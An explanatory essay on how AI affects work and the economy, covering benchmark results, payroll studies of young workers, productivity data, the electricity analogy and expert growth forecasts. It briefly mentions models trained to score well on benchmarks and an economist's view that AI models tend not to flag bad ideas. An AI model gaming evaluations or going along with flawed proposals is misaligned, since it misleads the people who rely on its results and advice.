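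In March 2026 the judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as the professional's or better 83 percent of the time. The best score six months earlier was 47.6 percent, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Newer models are better still, but Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks them only against each other, so it doesn't show how far ahead of people they are. Claude Opus 5.5 led in November with a rating that implies it would win about 82 percent of comparisons with the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

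One task in the GDPval benchmark is to make a stage plan for a touring band. The instructions list each musician's microphones and loudspeakers and specify which edge of the page is the front of the stage. A real technician would have to get this information from the band, and might have to redo the plan if a musician changed their mind. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such tasks would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

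The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The best system met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the test came out, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

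The lower scores are more likely due to the software the projects require than to how long they take. Many require skilled use of design and video software, which AI still handles badly, and AI did no worse on projects that took people longer. The index may therefore understate what AI can do in jobs that consist mostly of reading and writing.

Cost is also a problem. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the average project is worth about $580. A client would also have to find the one good result in every six, and AI does this poorly. An automated judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3 percent. In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show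 was crude and misshapen.

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. In November 2026 none of six models met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. A month earlier the best models had scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A researcher still has to finish a research plan that meets two thirds of the requirements, so models that score at this level save labour without replacing anyone.

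### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses its records to compare workers of the same age in occupations where AI can do more of the work with those in occupations where it can do less.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, an update from August 2026, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

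The 19 percent figure measures how far young people's employment in the more exposed occupations fell behind that in other occupations, not how much it fell. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others, so roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those they had.

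The gap could also have causes other than AI. American interest rates began to rise sharply in March 2022, eight months before the launch of ChatGPT, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by leaving out technology firms and computer occupations, and by adjusting for how exposed jobs were to higher interest rates and remote work. The gap remained, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

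The pattern of the losses also points to AI. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, but it held steady or grew where they mainly use it to assist their own work. Young people lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice. Higher interest rates would not obviously explain either pattern.

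But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so anything that hurt graduates would look like an effect of AI. Some of the divergence also began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. When the researchers allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results are in the same direction but depend more on the method of calculation. They say they cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused. It is reasonable to think AI caused some of it, because other researchers have found weaker hiring of young, exposed workers in both the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

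So far the change has appeared in employment much more than in base pay. Imas and colleagues' model of firms predicts the reverse, with wages falling first. Employers rarely cut existing employees' salaries, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, so the data could miss some of the change. Freelancers' earnings can adjust faster. Bengio and colleagues report that within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Another study they cite found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24 percent.

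### Studies that find little effect

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and employers who encouraged chatbot use with employers who didn't. All the groups faced the same interest rates and national economy, so neither could explain a difference between them.

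In 2025 Humlum and Vestergaard reported that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation they studied, and they ruled out effects larger than about 1 percent. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week, which is too little to change most people's pay. But these workers were using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could not complete a seven-hour assignment by themselves, so the study's strong evidence about those chatbots applies only weakly to the AI agents of 2026.

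An American study that Bengio and colleagues cite also found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its total employment. There could still be a large gap among young workers. Suppose young people in exposed jobs make up 3 percent of all workers. Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent gap and nobody who lost work found another job, total employment would be only about 0.6 percent lower. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves find no widespread loss of jobs.

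### Furman's 20 economists

AI might change an office a great deal without much effect on official statistics, as the debate over the White House Council of Economic Advisers shows. In October 2026 Jason Furman said that if he were running the council and had to choose between 20 staff economists and today's AI, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. As evidence of AI's abilities, he describes a program he built that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours.

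Furman thinks job titles are a poor guide to who is at risk. The National Economic Council, also in the White House, hires similar young people, but they spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. He expects most of them to be safer than even some senior economists at his old council, who mainly write analyses and email them to others.

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, objects that its work is more personal than this. He says a president wants to know how a jobs report fits that day's trip to Iowa, and he thinks AI can't read the room as this requires (Irwin, 2026, *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*). This is a good argument for keeping the people who brief the president, but Furman would keep them too.

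Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked with Furman, argues that the council's most important task is to stop bad ideas. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who was on its staff in the 1960s, used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Many staff economists are on loan from universities or the Federal Reserve, so they have less to lose by saying no than political appointees do. Sahm thinks that AI models, unlike people, tend not to point out bad ideas, according to 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026).

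Sahm's point about independence is stronger than her point about AI. Researchers could give models a set of flawed proposals and count how many they reject, and a model might well do better than a nervous junior economist. But a president would find it easier to ignore a model than a colleague who might resign.

Casey Mulligan, who served on the council under President Trump, reports the opposite of what Furman expects. He says the AI tools he built at two federal offices made research better and faster, which increased demand for it so much that the offices needed more economists. His account is the only one of these that describes what happened after an office adopted AI, though he is describing the effects of his own tools.

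If a future chair did what Furman suggests, hardly anyone would lose a permanent job, because most of the council's staff stay only a year or two. Instead, the White House would hire about 20 fewer economists. National accounts also value most government output at what it costs to produce, so having ten people do the work of 35 would reduce measured output even if the president got the same advice.

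### Productivity, firms and revenue

Most output comes from private business, where statisticians measure productivity better. Erik Brynjolfsson has estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Tawil reports that Brynjolfsson and Furman both argue that AI has begun to affect the figures, though others dispute its impact. One year of faster growth cannot settle the dispute, because American productivity also grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, long before AI chatbots were widely used, and then slowed to about 1.5 percent.

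The effect of AI on productivity so far should be small even if every experiment is right. If half of all workers use AI for a tenth of their hours and produce 25 percent more in those hours, total output rises by about 1.25 percent. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which ordinary ups and downs would hide. If the same workers used AI for half their hours, output would rise by more than 6 percent.

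Surveys suggest that most use of AI is still light. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025, but reported use by industry ranged from 18 percent in information to 1.4 percent in construction and agriculture. In a survey published in February 2026, economists including Nicholas Bloom questioned almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI regularly did so for only an hour or two a week.

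AI companies' revenue shows that customers find the technology worth buying, but it is a poor measure of what the economy gains. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, less than 0.05 percent of American GDP. Even $300 billion a year for the whole industry would equal only about 1 percent. A customer who pays $20 a month may gain $500 worth of time or nothing at all. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that electricity's greatest benefits appeared in the industries that used it, not in the electricity industry.

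### How factories adopted electricity

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew unusually fast for a decade. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

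A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected every machine to the shaft. Owners built factories with several storeys to keep machines close to the engine, and placed those that needed the most power nearest to it. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but organized the work as before.

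The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and managers who knew how to plan them, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still made money.

Many firms now use AI as the early adopters used the large motor, adding it without reorganizing their work. For example, an insurer might give its claims handlers a chatbot but still pass each claim through the same departments. To gain more, it might have to let AI settle simple claims from start to finish and retrain its staff to handle disputes. If 50 of its 1,000 employees spend two years on that change, the firm handles about 5 percent fewer claims per employee during that time, so its measured productivity falls even though those employees are building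 something valuable.

The comparison with electricity explains how AI can have strong abilities while the statistics show little effect, but it does not show that large gains will follow. A technology that never raises productivity would also show little effect in its first few years. AI also runs on computers that firms already own, so any benefits should arrive sooner than those of electricity did. The comparison therefore becomes a weaker explanation the longer the statistics show little effect.

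### Small effects or early ones

Some people take this evidence as a sign that AI's effects will stay small, because the gains, though real, cover a limited part of most jobs and benchmark scores exaggerate them. Hong, Burnham and Bye note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Others think the effects have barely begun. Most of the workplace studies tested AI from 2025 or earlier, and the employment data end in June 2026, only three months after GPT-5.4 scored 83 percent on GDPval. Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position and expect large effects that take decades to arrive.

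Several measurements over the next few years could help to tell these readings apart:

| Measurement | Effects staying small | Effects only beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that reorganise around AI | After three or four years, they do no better than similar firms | Their lead grows every year |
| Employment gap for young workers | It stops widening, or closes as hiring recovers | It spreads to workers in their thirties |
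| Freelance work that AI can do to a client's standard | Clients keep paying people as much for it | Spending on people falls soon after AI reaches the standard |
| American productivity growth | It returns to about 1.5 percent a year | It stays near 3 percent or rises further |

National productivity will be the slowest of these to show an effect, unless the effect is large. Suppose annual growth typically differs from its average by about one percentage point. Economists would then need about 16 years of data to distinguish a lasting rise of half a point from chance, four years for a rise of one point and only about a year for two points. A few more years of ordinary growth would therefore be strong evidence against an economic explosion already under way, but very weak evidence against a modest, lasting gain.

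Comparing firms could give an earlier answer, but well-run firms tend to adopt new technology first and would probably have pulled ahead anyway. A large company could avoid this problem by picking some of its offices at random and reorganising them around AI a year or two before the others. Most workplace experiments so far have given people a tool without changing the rest of their work, much as factory owners once installed electric motors but kept their shafts and belts.

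## What experts expect and why they disagree

The evidence so far could mean that AI's effects are small or that they are still at an early stage, so anyone planning for human-level AI has to rely partly on forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents took about eight hours on average.

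### Rapid AI and moderate growth

Respondents first estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

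The rapid scenario describes AI close to human level, along with capable robots. Even so, the median economist expected it to bring growth of only 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 percent in their overall forecasts. That extra growth would make the American economy about 25 percent larger by 2050. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent. It would fall to about 59 percent even with slow AI progress, largely because the population is ageing, so rapid AI would account for only part of the drop, roughly 10 million people. AI experts expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, at 5.3 percent, but no group's median was close to 30 percent.

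Economists explained that new technologies take decades to spread and that shortages of chips and power, trade wars and an ageing population would hold growth back. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but weaker ones for 2050, because AI and robots that matched people on cost would by then have had almost 20 years to spread. Growth of 3.5 percent would require something else to hold the economy back, such as weak links that machines still could not handle. But the economists were far from certain, and the median economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth in this scenario would be between 1 and 7 percent.

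### What the economists disagree about

Two economists can predict different growth rates because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that most disagreement was of the first kind. To test this, Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios and compared them with the rapid one. They then imagined picking a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from within that economist's range. The spread of the results has four sources:

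| Source of the spread in forecasts of growth to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7 percent |
| Different forecasts for the same scenario | 16.1 percent |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9 percent |
| Different views of how likely the scenarios are | 0.3 percent |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between economists, and the second is more than 50 times as large as the fourth. So the economists disagreed mostly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

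The economists' disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is has little effect on their overall growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But they typically expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so moving from 6.7 to 20 percent would raise an economist's overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. Their forecasts of growth in the rapid scenario itself differed more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

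The finding describes a group who mostly agree that the effects of rapid AI would be moderate, so it doesn't explain why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth. If an economist expected rapid AI to bring 30 percent growth, the same change in probability would raise their overall forecast by nearly four percentage points.

One such person took part as a superforecaster and wrote about it in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. The post gives the rapid scenario a 49 percent chance and predicts growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. It also questions whether anyone can separate what AI can do from how fast it spreads, since capable AI could speed up its own adoption. The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, so two people who chose the same one might imagine very different AI in 2050.

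Karger and colleagues accept that some respondents may have pictured different abilities, but found the written explanations fairly consistent. They also compared their results with those of another panel, which thought rapid progress more likely but made similar economic forecasts. That supports their conclusion for the next few years more than for 2050.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Anton Korinek and colleagues, Anthropic Institute, September 2026) calculates a growth rate from assumptions that readers can change, rather than asking experts for one. Korinek's earlier models point towards faster growth, and those of his co-author Charles Jones point towards slower growth.

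| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| How often people or firms use it on those tasks | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
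| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Annual growth | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
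| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Two further assumptions set how easily displaced workers can change occupation and how quickly other employers create jobs for them.

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it for those tasks 40 percent of the time, so it does or assists with 12 percent of all work. This raises productivity across the economy by only about 3 percent. Most of the remaining gain in GDP comes from investment, because automation makes machines more profitable and firms buy about 14 percent more of them.

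Total pay in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore the income of people in cognitive jobs and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off.

The results for workers depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to measure. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 10 percent higher than without AI, but it would be 9 percent lower if investment responded only a third as strongly to higher returns. In the main version, 18 percent of cognitive workers have no job, but employers might cut pay instead of jobs. If wages adjusted immediately, pay in cognitive jobs would fall by 42 percent and hardly anyone would become unemployed.

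The model leaves out financial crises, catastrophic risks and advances in robotics. It also ignores the possibility that people who lost their jobs would spend less and cause further job losses. In the model, AI speeds up research only slightly, and some important ways research and automation could reinforce each other are missing, so even the extreme scenario cannot lead to explosive economic growth. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because robots could matter much more after that. They do not say how likely each scenario is.

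Anthropic would benefit if investors and customers expected AI to have large effects. The paper states that its views are the authors' own, and its scenarios include one in which AI hardly matters. Its assumptions are explicit, so a reader who distrusts the company can substitute their own.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. That implies average growth of about 3.6 percent a year over the second half of the decade. When Karger and colleagues directly asked members of the public for a growth rate, the median answer was about 2.5 percent.

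How researchers ask the question therefore seems to matter a great deal. People may underestimate the combined effect of several changes, or they may be allowing for obstacles that the model leaves out.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the public's answers with those of Anthropic's staff. Ninety-one percent of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of staff expect that it can do at least 80 percent of their current work, compared with 5 percent of American workers. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median staff member's answers imply growth of 17.1 percent in 2030 in the model, against 5.4 percent for the public. Beliefs about how much time AI saves account for the largest part of this difference.

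The two groups nevertheless seem to reason about jobs in much the same way. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff and the public thus appear to disagree mainly about AI itself, whereas Karger's economists disagreed mainly about its effects. These findings are compatible because they concern different people. But the gap between 17.1 and 5.4 percent cannot show whether the two groups hold different economic theories, because the same model produced both figures.

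Anthropic's staff use advanced AI every day, so they may have noticed abilities that the public has not. But their work suits AI unusually well, and many of them stand to gain if the company succeeds. A programmer who finishes a task in a quarter of the usual time learns something about AI's effect on programming, but little about how long AI will take to change a hospital.

### Dates for human-level AI

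The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that another panel made in April and May. To count as AGI, a commercial system would have to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful desk work they do, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

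The typical expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century. Assuming it did, they gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Overall, then, they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 percent, somewhat less likely than not.

The same experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as the invention of agriculture. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the moderate growth the economists expected, although the two surveys had different respondents. Some respondents may have been thinking of effects on power or culture that would not show up in GDP.

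Individual forecasters have given much earlier dates. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Ege Erdil, who had earlier examined the case for explosive growth with Tamay Besiroglu, was more cautious in a debate that Patel published later that month. He saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

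Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about fields that need slow experiments. But even Erdil's date for automating everything is ten years earlier than the panel's median date for automating desk work alone.

### How much weight to give the forecasts

Several forecasts of AI's abilities have soon proved too cautious. In the spring survey, the median expert forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete programming tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In July 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute 2025). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group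 of experts it reviewed had brought forward its predicted dates for AGI in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

These mistakes are a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than the panels predict, but a much weaker reason to expect faster economic growth. AI exceeded many forecasts of its abilities while national output stayed close to its old trend, so economists who expected a long delay before AI raised growth have not yet been proved wrong.

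Who answers a survey also affects the results. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed the survey. The critic on Bayesian Investor suspects that the AI company employees who expected the most from AI were too busy to take part. The survey paid respondents for their time and offered prizes for the best explanations, but not for accurate forecasts. It also showed them charts of past growth, which Karger and colleagues admit may have pulled the forecasts towards historical rates. Superforecasters have the best record, but it comes mainly from geopolitical questions, where the past is usually a better guide.

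The forecasts for 2030 will be easy to check. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly differ before 2028, then diverge quickly. Growth of 15 percent in 2029 would show that nearly all the economists had been badly wrong, while growth of 2.5 percent would be equally strong evidence against the forecasts of Anthropic's staff. But growth of 2.5 percent would hardly change the argument about 2050.
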